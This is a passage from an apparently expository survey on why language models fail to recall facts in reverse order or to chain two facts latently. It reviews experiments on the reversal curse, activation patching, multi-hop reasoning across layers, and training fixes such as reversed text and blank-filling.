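| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 64.7% | 91.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 92.8% | 85.6% |

Written reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap from nine points to two. It narrowed the gap less in GPT-4.1, which the researchers had to prompt to reason because OpenAI had not trained it to, and not at all in the Gemma 3 models. The columns that include reasoning slightly overstate the results a user would see with reasoning switched on, because a model that reasons sometimes fails to recall a fact it can recall without reasoning.

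Reverse questions were generally no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Largely for this reason, Calderon and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that "the reversal curse is a recall problem."

GPT-5's nine-point gap is small compared with GPT-3's near-total failure to reverse facts about invented people. One likely reason is that WikiProfile takes the order of a fact from a single Wikipedia page. Another page, perhaps one about the Boardwalk club, may name the club before Oasis. A model trained on both pages has seen the fact in both orders, so the "reverse" question is also a direct one for that model.

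Many reverse questions also contain an extra clue. Several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question whose answer is *There's Still Tomorrow* has to mention its director, Paola Cortellesi. A model could name the film from the director alone. For both reasons, GPT-5's score of 74 per cent does not measure how well it can reverse a fact it has read in only one order.

### How much the definitions decide

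Both encoding tasks follow the order of the source text. For example, they show the model the page on Love and Money and ask for Bobby Paterson, but never the reverse. Calderon and colleagues left out a reverse version because the preceding text would often give away the answer, which is frequently the page's title. Their reason is sensible, but the test therefore counts a missing reverse link as a recall failure.

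If a GPT-3 model had learned about Daphne Barrington only from text that put her name first, and could complete the training sentence but not answer the reversed question, WikiProfile would count the fact as encoded and record a recall failure. Yet such models showed no sign of having a reverse link to recall. The first view predicts this same result, so a fact that fails only in reverse cannot help us choose between the two views.

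For 40 to 50 per cent of the facts that the larger models did not know, they failed only the reverse questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall 35 per cent of its encoded facts when tested on all four questions, but only 17 per cent when tested on just the two direct ones. Dropping the reverse questions lowered the figure for Gemini-3-Pro from 26 to 13 per cent. With reasoning allowed, it lowered the figure from 13 to 5 per cent for GPT-5 and from 11 to under 5 per cent for Gemini-3-Pro.

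The remaining failures on direct questions are better evidence for the second view, because a missing reverse link cannot explain them. GPT-5 could give answers like Paterson when it saw the page, but in about one case in six it could not reliably give them from a direct question.

Some of these failures may still come from a missing link. The encoding tasks supply all the text before the answer. The model Allen-Zhu and Li trained on unvaried biographies could complete a biography from the preceding text, so it had encoded Anya Forger's employer by WikiProfile's definition. Leading models are trained on text that describes most subjects in many wordings, so this problem is probably less common in them, but it could still affect rare facts that appear in only one or two documents.

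The pass marks also widen the gap between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model answers at least one of two questions correctly, but as known only if it answers all four of another set correctly. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing any question, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of facts would count as encoded but only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent as known, even though the questions were all equally hard. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. Even so, GPT-5's 95 per cent for encoding and 62 per cent for direct recall are not directly comparable.

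Calderon and colleagues checked whether looking only at encoded facts favoured direct questions, which have the same answers as the encoding tasks. Reverse questions were still harder when the researchers included all the facts. This confirms the gap, but it does not establish whether the reverse link is in the weights.

### Learning how to retrieve before learning the fact

A controlled experiment can avoid these problems by keeping what a model learns the same and changing only the questions it saw earlier. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, did this mainly with made-up pairs of countries and capitals and Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters.

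Two copies of the model went through two stages of training. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms: the statement, "Capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and an instruction to name the capital. Both copies read the same amount of text. In the second stage, both trained on the same 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Any difference in how well they retrieve the new facts must therefore come from the first stage.

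| Request for a new fact | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well, as far as the researchers could measure. They also gave almost the same probability to the right answer after the original statement. Yet one copy could not produce a single capital when prompted with "- Capital of X:". It still produced none after training on the new facts for four times as long.

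The first stage did not need to contain useful facts. When every country was paired with another country's capital, the model later answered 63.9 per cent of the list-style requests (those starting with a hyphen) about the new facts. When the model learned about currencies instead of capitals, it answered 90 per cent. The model had learned how to respond to a kind of request, whatever the answers were. This resembles the celebrity result, in which practice with some people's biographies made other people's details easier to extract.

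The benefit did not extend to every unfamiliar request. Accuracy stayed low on two requests in the table, "X capital:" and "X's capital is", which share no pair of neighbouring tokens with the training forms. The list-style request is hardly new, because it differs from one of the five training forms only by its hyphen. The ending of the request mattered most. For the copy trained only on statements, changing the colon in the list-style request to "is" raised accuracy from zero to 94.8 per cent.

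Jang and colleagues then tested whether the missing answers were in the weights. They used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the network into another. They took the vector just before the answer in a successful request and put it in the same place in a list-style request that had failed. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3 per cent. Patching in the opposite direction reduced accuracy on the original statement from 99.7 to 2.3 per cent.

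The copied vector might have contained the answer, so the researchers also took vectors from requests about other countries. These worked almost as well, restoring 95.1 per cent of the answers, although they could not have supplied the right capital. Even a vector from "The weather today is" restored 73.4 per cent. The network must therefore have had the link from country to capital in its weights, and the wrong ending had stopped it from producing the answer.

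In a last test, the researchers trained the model on the usual statements about new facts, but shifted the vector before each answer towards the one that a different form of request would produce. After training, with no further intervention, the model answered 94.3 per cent of requests of the form "The capital of X:", compared with 2.4 per cent after normal training. A random shift of the same size gave only 10 per cent.

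This is the best evidence here for the second view's central claim, because it shows that a model can score zero on a request and still have the answer. But every request gave the country and asked for the capital, the same order as in the training text. Patching could restore the answer because training had already linked the country to its capital. The experiment did not test whether similar patching would let the model name the country from its capital, so it does not show that the reversal curse has the same cause.

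Leading models may still answer questions that end in a colon. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more capable small model, answered 60.3 per cent of the list-style requests after training on statements alone, probably because its original training had included many such lists. This may also be why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in models trained on far more varied text.

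## Third view: the network runs out of layers before it reaches the second fact

Both views so far concern a single lookup. A two-hop question such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" needs two, and a model can fail it even when both facts are stored in it. The third view is that the fixed order of the layers causes this failure. Because information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, the network can look up John Lennon's wife only in layers above the one where it identifies Lennon. If it identifies him at layer 20 and the link from Lennon to Yoko Ono is in layer 10, it can't use that link.

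Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that this view implies a rough numerical prediction. If each fact sits in one randomly chosen layer, the first fact will sit below the second in half of all pairs, so a model should answer about half of the two-hop questions whose separate hops it knows. Extra copies of the facts raise that share. With two randomly placed copies of each fact, the lookup fails only if both copies of the second fact sit below both copies of the first. That is one of six equally likely arrangements, so the model should succeed about 83 per cent of the time. If models score far below 50 per cent, an unlucky order of storage can't be the whole cause.

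### One question, layer by layer

Biran and colleagues looked for the two lookups inside six open models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and phrased each as an unfinished sentence, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model might answer "Yoko Ono" simply because she is famous, or because her name often appears near the song's. To rule out such shortcuts, they dropped a question if the model also gave the right answer to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". For each model, they took about 170 to 660 questions that it answered correctly, and a similar number that it got wrong although it could answer both hops separately.

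To find out what a vector contained, they used a method called Patchscopes, which copies the vector into a different prompt. That prompt lists a few entities with short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation") and ends with a placeholder. They put the vector in the placeholder's position and let the model continue the text. If the model writes about John Lennon, the vector must have contained some representation of him.

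The table gives the average layer at which each step first appeared in Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. It uses "Imagine" as an example to represent several hundred questions.

| Step | Position in the text | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennon becomes readable | "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information from "Imagine" reaches the last word | "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Ono becomes readable | "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |
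| An MLP first favours the word the model will output | "is" | 27.8 | 24.6 |

When the model answers correctly, the lower layers encode Lennon in the vector at "Imagine". Attention then carries information from there to "is", where the model makes its prediction. The researchers detected this transfer partly by blocking attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and checking whether the output changed. A few layers later the vector at "is" encodes Ono, and near the last layer the MLPs make her name the most likely next word.

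On average, when the model failed, information left "Imagine" at layer 7.5, but Lennon did not become readable there until layer 11.9. The model seems to have passed information on before it had completed the first hop. These averages don't all cover the same questions, because Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 46 per cent of this model's cases. In two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

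Across all six models, the researchers could read the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 41 to 78 per cent of cases. Both extremes come from questions the models got wrong, so many failures must happen after the first hop has succeeded.

The steps also don't always follow the order the example suggests. In three of the models, the answer became readable at the last word at an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity did there. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tests whether successive hops occupy successive layers.

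An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), also found that the second hop was weaker. It used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Changing the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" made the network's internal vectors point more strongly to Stevie Wonder about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers strengthened that signal directly, the output moved closer to the model's answer about Stevie Wonder's mother 60 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent on each test. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters improved the first result considerably but left the second almost unchanged.

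### Feeding a later state back into an earlier layer

If the network finds Lennon too late, running that result through the earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a form of activation patching they call back-patching. They ran a question through the network and recorded the vector at one position in a later layer. Then they ran the question again, placed that vector at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the network continue, so the earlier layers could process what the later layers had produced.

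Back-patching repaired between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the position. But the researchers counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and choosing one that works requires knowing the answer, so these figures are upper bounds on what any practical rule for choosing the layers could achieve. The finding that back-patching kept 100 per cent of the correct answers correct relies on the same lenient rule.

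Luck could also explain some of the repairs, because there were so many attempts. If each of 496 independent attempts had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer, 39 per cent of questions would count as repaired. The real attempts are far from independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. The successes also weren't scattered at random. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching never worked when the vector went into one of the highest layers. At the last word, it worked best when the vector came from the upper layers and went into the lower ones. One would expect this pattern if the network needed another chance at the lookup.

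A successful repair doesn't prove that the network had run out of layers. Back-patching might sometimes work only by moving the network out of an unhelpful state, as Jang and colleagues' vector from a sentence about the weather did when it restored missing capitals.

### Right answers without a second lookup

A model can also answer a two-hop question without performing two hops. If many web pages mention a song and the singer's wife together, the model may learn a direct link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such cases. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped any question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. They also dropped questions a model could guess without the starting entity. This left at most 7,232 questions, such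 as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born.

When OpenAI's GPT-4o knew both facts, it answered only 7.6 per cent of these questions latently, compared with 92.8 per cent when it could write out its reasoning. The average score across models was about three times as high on a similar set of questions without the precautions. Studies that do not check for shortcuts can therefore greatly overstate how well models combine facts.

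GPT-4o scored 84.5 per cent when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7 per cent when it was a year. The bridge was a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, so the overall score mostly reflects those questions. Only 166 questions had a country as the bridge, but the small sample can't explain a gap of nearly 80 points.

In its simplest form, the third view cannot explain the gap by itself, because GPT-4o has the same layers whether the bridge is a country or a year. The network may find countries earlier or more reliably. In Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, Yang and colleagues could read the bridge entity inside the network more often when it was a country. They suspect that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined.

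Some latent reasoning emerges from ordinary pretraining. The researchers checked hundreds of saved versions of OLMo 7B, whose training data they could search in full. For 110 two-hop questions, the model could recall both facts at some stage of training. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, although the starting entity and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. In 12 of those cases, it learned the separate facts before it began to combine them.

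### Putting the facts in the right layers

Invented facts avoid shortcuts, because no existing text can link the start of the chain to its end. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing." They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts. For 450 chains, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, so the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts, with 30 paraphrases of each.

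The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they answered two-hop questions about the 243 chains no better than chance. The two open models gave the correct city no higher probability than a city taken from another question. If the order of storage were the only difficulty, the models should have answered about half of the questions correctly.

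The researchers then tried to put the facts in the right order by training Llama 3 8B on the first facts while changing only layers 0 to 12, and on the second facts while changing only layers 12 to 24. The network should have been able to find Hay in its lower layers and her birthplace in the layers above, but it still scored at about chance. The test was imperfect because the staged training weakened the model's recall of the single facts, though it could still combine some of them in writing.

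Another attempt added a training signal that pushed a vector in the tenth layer to represent the bridge entity. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop answers did not improve.

Balesni and colleagues had more success combining a new fact with one the model had already learned. They taught Llama 3 8B that Scala was the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and relied on it having already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without writing anything first. It could recall only about 65 per cent of the real facts, so it could not have scored much higher than 65 per cent. The model must have combined the two facts itself, because no text had linked Nadia to Odersky.

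The new fact was always the first hop and the old fact the second. This order matters because the researchers suspect that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity changing from an output to an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce Hay as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it receives her name as an input at the lowest layer. A latent two-hop question requires the network to use its internal output as an input, and the two may have different forms. Writing the name down converts the output into an input the network can use.

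### Learning a fact once for each position

The layers above the first lookup might also lack the second fact. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested whether a network has to learn every fact twice, once for the first hop and again, in higher layers, for the second.

They worked from how much a network of a given size can hold. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people, each with 17 relations to others, such as mother or boss. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. A network could answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" in three ways:

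| Method | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Store each fact once and use the same store twice | 1,000 × 17 × 10 = 170,000 bits |
| Store each fact twice, in lower and higher layers | 2 × 170,000 = 340,000 bits |
| Memorise the answer to every two-hop question | 1,000 × 17 × 17 × 10 = 2,890,000 bits |

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a well-trained network holds about 2 bits per parameter. Johnston and colleagues later trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on two-hop questions and compared how much the networks learned with that limit. The results best fit a model in which each fact is stored twice. When the networks could write the intermediate name first, the results fit a model in which each fact is stored once.

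The measurements are indirect. On single-hop questions, the networks held only about 1.6 bits per parameter. Probes trained to find the bridge entity inside the networks could not distinguish networks that seemed to combine facts from those that seemed to memorise every answer. But the way the networks generalised supported the idea of two copies. They could answer a new two-hop question if training had used each of its facts in the same position in another two-hop question. They failed if a fact had never appeared in that position, even though training had always included it as a single-hop question.

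Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a small GPT-2-style network from scratch on artificial facts and never used certain facts as the second hop of a training question. The network then failed every kind of test question that used those facts second, but could still use them first. With enough training, it could even use a fact as the first hop when it had seen that fact only on its own.

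The reason is the mask described earlier, which stops later words from affecting earlier ones. In the artificial language, a single fact reads "Bob, mother" and a two-hop question reads "Bob, mother, boss". The text up to "mother" is the same in both, so the network's vector at that word is identical. Training on the single fact therefore also trains the first half of the two-hop question. Training on "Alice, boss" does not train the second half in the same way, because "boss" follows different text there than in "Bob, mother, boss". Ye and colleagues therefore call the success on the first hop "illusory". That seems too harsh, since the network does give the right answers, but its success on the first hop is little reason to expect success on the second. The first-hop success also appeared only when 80 per cent of the facts had been used in two-hop training questions, not when 50 or 30 per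 cent had.

Early in training, when the network had memorised its data but could not yet answer new two-hop questions, the researchers could already decode 92 per cent of the bridge entities that came from facts used in two-hop training. Being able to decode John Lennon from inside a network therefore does not show that the network can use him to find Yoko Ono.

### Why the upper layers lack the second fact

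Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated this kind of experiment and examined what the upper layers had learned. They trained an 8-layer network on 40,000 artificial facts. All of these appeared in training as single facts, and 95 per cent also appeared in two-hop questions. The other 5 per cent are "unfamiliar" only in that they never appeared in a two-hop question, and the network could still answer direct questions about them.

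The researchers also trained a looped network, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so information in effect passes through the same four layers twice.

| First hop | Second hop | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Perfect | 100% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Near chance | 97% |
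| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Near chance | 84% |

Suppose an ordinary network learns "Lennon, spouse, Ono" only as a single fact. Its lower layers learn to get from Lennon's name in the input to Ono. The upper layers only have to turn her internal representation into an output, so they never learn the link between the two. In a two-hop question, Lennon appears only around the fifth layer, and the network fails because the upper layers lack that link.

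Two tests support this account. In the first, a linear formula could predict the network's final vector from its layer 5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for two-hop questions. This suggests that for single facts the upper layers did little more than pass on a result. In the second, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the unfamiliar facts, using internal vectors as input instead of words. The network became much better at using those facts as a second hop, even though this training included no two-hop questions.

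The looped network succeeds because its second pass uses the same weights, and therefore the same facts, as its first. Information passes through eight layers in both networks, so the ordinary one had enough layers for a second lookup but had not learned what it needed to perform one. Looping fixed the problem less completely in a network based on Meta's Llama design, which scored 83 per cent when only the second hop was unfamiliar and 54 per cent when both were. On sentences made from real Wikidata facts, the corresponding scores for the two designs were 74 to 79 per cent and 62 to 66 per cent.

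Sharing weights doesn't always help with facts that a model learns later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took networks with shared weights that could already combine facts and taught them 2,000 new ones. The networks could soon use a new fact as the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, they found the right bridge entity but failed to give the answer. Looping worked better for Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because they had included their unfamiliar facts from the start of training.

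An ordinary network can also learn to use such facts with better training data. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an 8-layer network on a smaller artificial dataset and showed it each individual fact in an additional format, with a meaningless token that moved the fact to the position of a second hop. The network then learned to answer two-hop questions made from facts it had never seen combined. Showing only those facts in the additional format did not work. The format also failed when the training data contained no two-hop questions. The network therefore needed both some examples of combining facts and a format that linked those examples to the other facts.

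These experiments use small networks and artificial languages, and Ye and colleagues warn that large models may work differently. But the experiments help explain the mixed results from fine-tuning. When Balesni and colleagues taught a model two new facts, it had never used the second one as a second hop. By contrast, pretraining had probably given it plenty of practice in getting from Scala to Martin Odersky in other contexts, so it could sometimes get there from Nadia too. Such practice may also explain why GPT-4o did so well with countries, if text about universities and people often goes on to mention facts about their countries.

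### How far capable models have moved

By January 2026, the best models could answer many latent two-hop questions about real facts. One test used questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The questions combined facts such as atomic numbers, ages at death, prize winners and US states in ways unlikely to appear in any training text. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. The models had to answer immediately, but in some runs the prompt included filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question.

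| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 answered only 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of three-hop questions correctly, even with its best prompt format. Progress has not been steady, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Missing facts do not explain Opus 4.5's failures, because it answered 99.7 per cent of the single hops correctly and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

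The scores for Gemini-3-Pro are less certain than the others because Google provides no way to turn off its reasoning. To work around this, the test supplied the beginning of the model's reply, gave it 20 worked examples and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. This unusual set-up may have lowered its scores. The model may also have sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text, which would have raised them. Hidden reasoning seems unlikely to explain much, because the test allowed only 20 tokens of output, a much higher limit made no substantial difference, and the model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped most.

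The choice of facts also affected the results. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini-3-Pro's fell from 60 to 53.

A simple shortage of layers doesn't easily explain why filler tokens help. Filler gives the network more positions to work in but no more layers, so the longest chain of steps it can perform stays the same. Filler may instead give it more chances to complete the same lookup in parallel. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler did.

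The drop from three hops to four looks more like a real limit on depth. With filler, Gemini-3-Pro kept a little over half its accuracy when the test went from two hops to three. If it had kept the same share again, it would have scored about 19 per cent on four hops, well above chance. It may have run out of layers by four hops, although those questions also used a different mix of facts.

Putting the facts in the prompt removes the need to recall them, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in joining them. Joining them remains hard for smaller models. In November 2026, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* reported on models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which three other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those other three. Guessing among the three years would score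 33.3 per cent. The transformers scored only about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when the prompt contained a table of possible values for each hop. With the question and tables repeated, it correctly answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop questions without written reasoning. Its layers can therefore carry out four steps in a row when each step only involves finding a match in the prompt. Recalling a fact from the weights probably takes more layers than finding a match, so the network could still run out of layers when it has to recall all four facts.

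## Is the reverse link missing from the weights, or present and unreached?

When a model is asked about the Boardwalk club and cannot name Oasis, its weights may lack the link from the club to the band, or the link may be present but the question doesn't lead the model to use it. Researchers can get better evidence than the failure itself by letting models pick the answer from a list, changing their training until the failure goes away, and examining the internals of the models that no longer fail.

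### Picking the answer from a list

Calderon and colleagues base their case for the second view mainly on multiple-choice questions. They argue that if a model had no link from the club to the band, it should do badly on the reverse question in any format. But when they listed the right answer with three plausible alternatives of the same type, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They infer that the models hold the association in both directions and fail only at producing the answer.

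That inference is premature, because a list of options changes the task. Suppose a model has only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk. If a user asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the model has no link that starts from the Boardwalk. But if the prompt also lists Oasis, Blur, Pulp and Suede, the model can use the link in the direction it learned, by recalling where each band played its first gig and choosing the one that matches.

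This reading also predicts the pattern Calderon and colleagues found. A direct multiple-choice question gives the band and lists several clubs, so the model can recall the band's club and find it in the list. A reverse question lists four bands, and the model can recall the club for each. Both formats depend on the same forward link, so neither should be much harder than the other. The comparison also covers only encoded facts, which are by definition facts the model can complete in the forward order. Reverse questions may even be easier, because the model has four bands to look up and can rule out Blur if it knows where Blur first played.

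*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) provides a useful test. Lin, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned six open chat models on facts about the invented people from the original reversal experiments, then asked both open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The table gives the range across the six models. Scores on the open-ended questions measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the response.

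| Order in the training text | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

After name-first training, the models could almost never produce a name from a description but usually picked the right name from a list. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand that the name and the description belong together. But a forward link from each listed name to its description would produce the same result.

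In the description-first results, these models could nearly always produce the right name when given a description, but they did no better than chance at picking the same name from four options. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a link that exists.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names. When they asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, the fact usually began with a name from the question or the options, regardless of the order used in the training text. One model had learned that the composer of an underwater symphony was Uriah Hawthorne. Given that description and four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the symphony, and chose him. If description-first training had also built a link from names to descriptions, a model that starts from names should have been able to use it.

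Association alone does not explain the results well either. Each name appeared with its description in both groups, yet only name-first training helped the models choose the right answer. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three did not help the description-first group. Adding multiple-choice questions about other people improved the models' answers about those people only. The cause of the habit is unclear, though Lin and colleagues consider bias in the pretraining text one possible cause.

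A cleaner experiment would test the same facts with the options hidden. Researchers could train a model on invented facts that put the name first, then prompt it with a description and compare the probabilities it gives four names as the next words, without listing those names in the prompt. A model with a reverse link should favour the right name whether or not the prompt lists the options, while a model with only the forward link should favour it only when the prompt lists them.

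Two studies have in effect each run half of this experiment on the same invented people. Berglund and colleagues left the names out of the prompt and found that the right name was no more likely than a random one. Lin and colleagues included them, and their models chose the right one about 65 to 78 per cent of the time. A forward link alone would produce both results, although the two studies used different models and training settings.

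To make the comparison on WikiProfile, researchers would need a model whose probabilities they can read, such as Gemma 3, and would have to correct for some names being more common than others. They could also block the model from looking up facts at the listed names. If its score on reverse questions then fell to chance, it had probably been using the forward link.

### Training the missing prediction

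Several changes to training reduce the reversal curse, some by training the model to predict A from B. The success of these methods shows that a network can learn the reverse link, but it doesn't show that ordinary training had already produced one.

The most direct change is to reverse the text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every passage twice, once as written and once backwards. In one example, a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth ends with his mother's name. The reversed version begins "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends "born was Cruise". The model still predicts from left to right, but it has to predict "Cruise" after reading "Pfeiffer".

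On an artificial task with five-word names, training on text with the order of all the words reversed gave 2 per cent accuracy on unseen reversals, compared with 100 per cent when each name was kept whole and zero with ordinary training. A model that has learned "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" from word-by-word reversal still has to put the name back in order, and this gets harder as names get longer.

In tests on invented people, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at recalling names from descriptions rose from zero to 90 per cent when the reversal kept names whole. It reached 99 per cent when the reversal instead cut the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reversed their order. Segment reversal also raised accuracy from 4 to 70 per cent on the harder task of recalling a description from a name when the training text had put the description first. On that task, a reversal that kept only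 names whole scrambled the descriptions, and accuracy was 6 per cent.

Reversed text can leave other gaps. On biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, the method raised recall of a person's full name from zero to 99 per cent when the model was given all six details. Given only the birth date, the model still scored zero. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the details, so the model can learn to predict it from the whole set without learning to predict it from any one of them. This resembles the failure with Anya Forger's employer, where the model needed the surrounding details to reach the fact.

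The gains were also smaller in pretraining. Given a celebrity's parent, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained half on ordinary text and half on reversed text named the celebrity within ten attempts 10.4 per cent of the time. A model trained on ordinary text alone, with the same amount of computation, did so 3.9 per cent of the time.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, kept the training text in its original order and changed the prediction task. They used GLM, which can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. After next-token training on name-first facts, both sizes of GLM they tested scored zero on reverse questions. After blank-filling training on the same facts, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 88 per cent and the 10-billion-parameter version scored 74 per cent.

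The model and the facts were the same, so the difference comes from the task. When the task hides "Daphne Barrington" and leaves the film title visible, the network has to predict the director from the film. Lv and colleagues also adapted Llama to read in both directions during training, which raised its reverse accuracy by about 70 points. It went back to reading from left to right to answer questions.

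### Why filling a blank carries over to a reverse question

Filling a blank is not quite the same as answering a reverse question. The model practises on "[blank] is B", with the blank before B, but the question has the form "B is [blank]". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains why practice on one form can help with the other. In a one-layer diffusion model, which learns by filling in blanks, a visible token B at position j adds this amount to the score for A at the blank in position i:

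contribution = α_ij · Y_AB

Here α_ij is the attention that the blank pays to B, which depends on their positions. Y_AB is a stored weight for how strongly B supports A, and it is the same wherever B stands. With learning rate η, one training step on "[blank] is B" raises Y_AB by at least

η · α_ij · (1 − p),

where p is the probability the model currently gives to A. When B later comes before the blank, the network can use the same Y_AB, as long as it still pays enough attention to B. Left-to-right training on "A is B" strengthens Y_BA instead, the weight for predicting B from A. In the four-name table used earlier, hiding "Cruise" in "Cruise Pfeiffer" would finally change the Pfeiffer row.

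As the theory predicts, accuracy on reverse questions depended on how the network represented position. The researchers trained one-layer networks only on sequences with A before B. When position was part of B's own representation, the network answered 11.5 per cent of reverse questions on sequences of ten tokens. It answered 43.1 per cent with the rotary method common in current models, where position affects only attention, and 99.8 per cent with a simpler method that adds a distance penalty to attention. A comparable left-to-right network scored zero.

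The researchers also fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three left-to-right models on facts stated in only one direction. The table shows the models' accuracy in the other direction.

| Facts in the training text | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Child, then parent | 43.7% | 54.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
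| Entity, relation and description (T-REx) | 81.5% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Masking therefore supplies the missing prediction, and the network reuses it in a new position. The researchers say their theory does not show that a model works out what an inverse relation means.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether masking could work without that prediction. They trained BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and Gemma 3 4B, a left-to-right model. Each of Gemma's training examples gave a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence, so that the model had to restore the missing words. BERT answered 86.4 per cent of reverse questions about invented celebrities correctly, and Gemma 45.0 per cent. They then repeated the training but never hid A. Words in the relation and in B could still be hidden, but reverse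 accuracy fell to zero.

The same thing happened with pairs of nonsense words and with a small symbolic dataset. In a companion test, the researchers hid A and the relation but never B, so B was in the network's input at every training step. The network still could not produce B, even when they asked for it in the trained order. Reading a name while predicting something else had not taught the network to produce that name.

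### Reversing a fact without that practice

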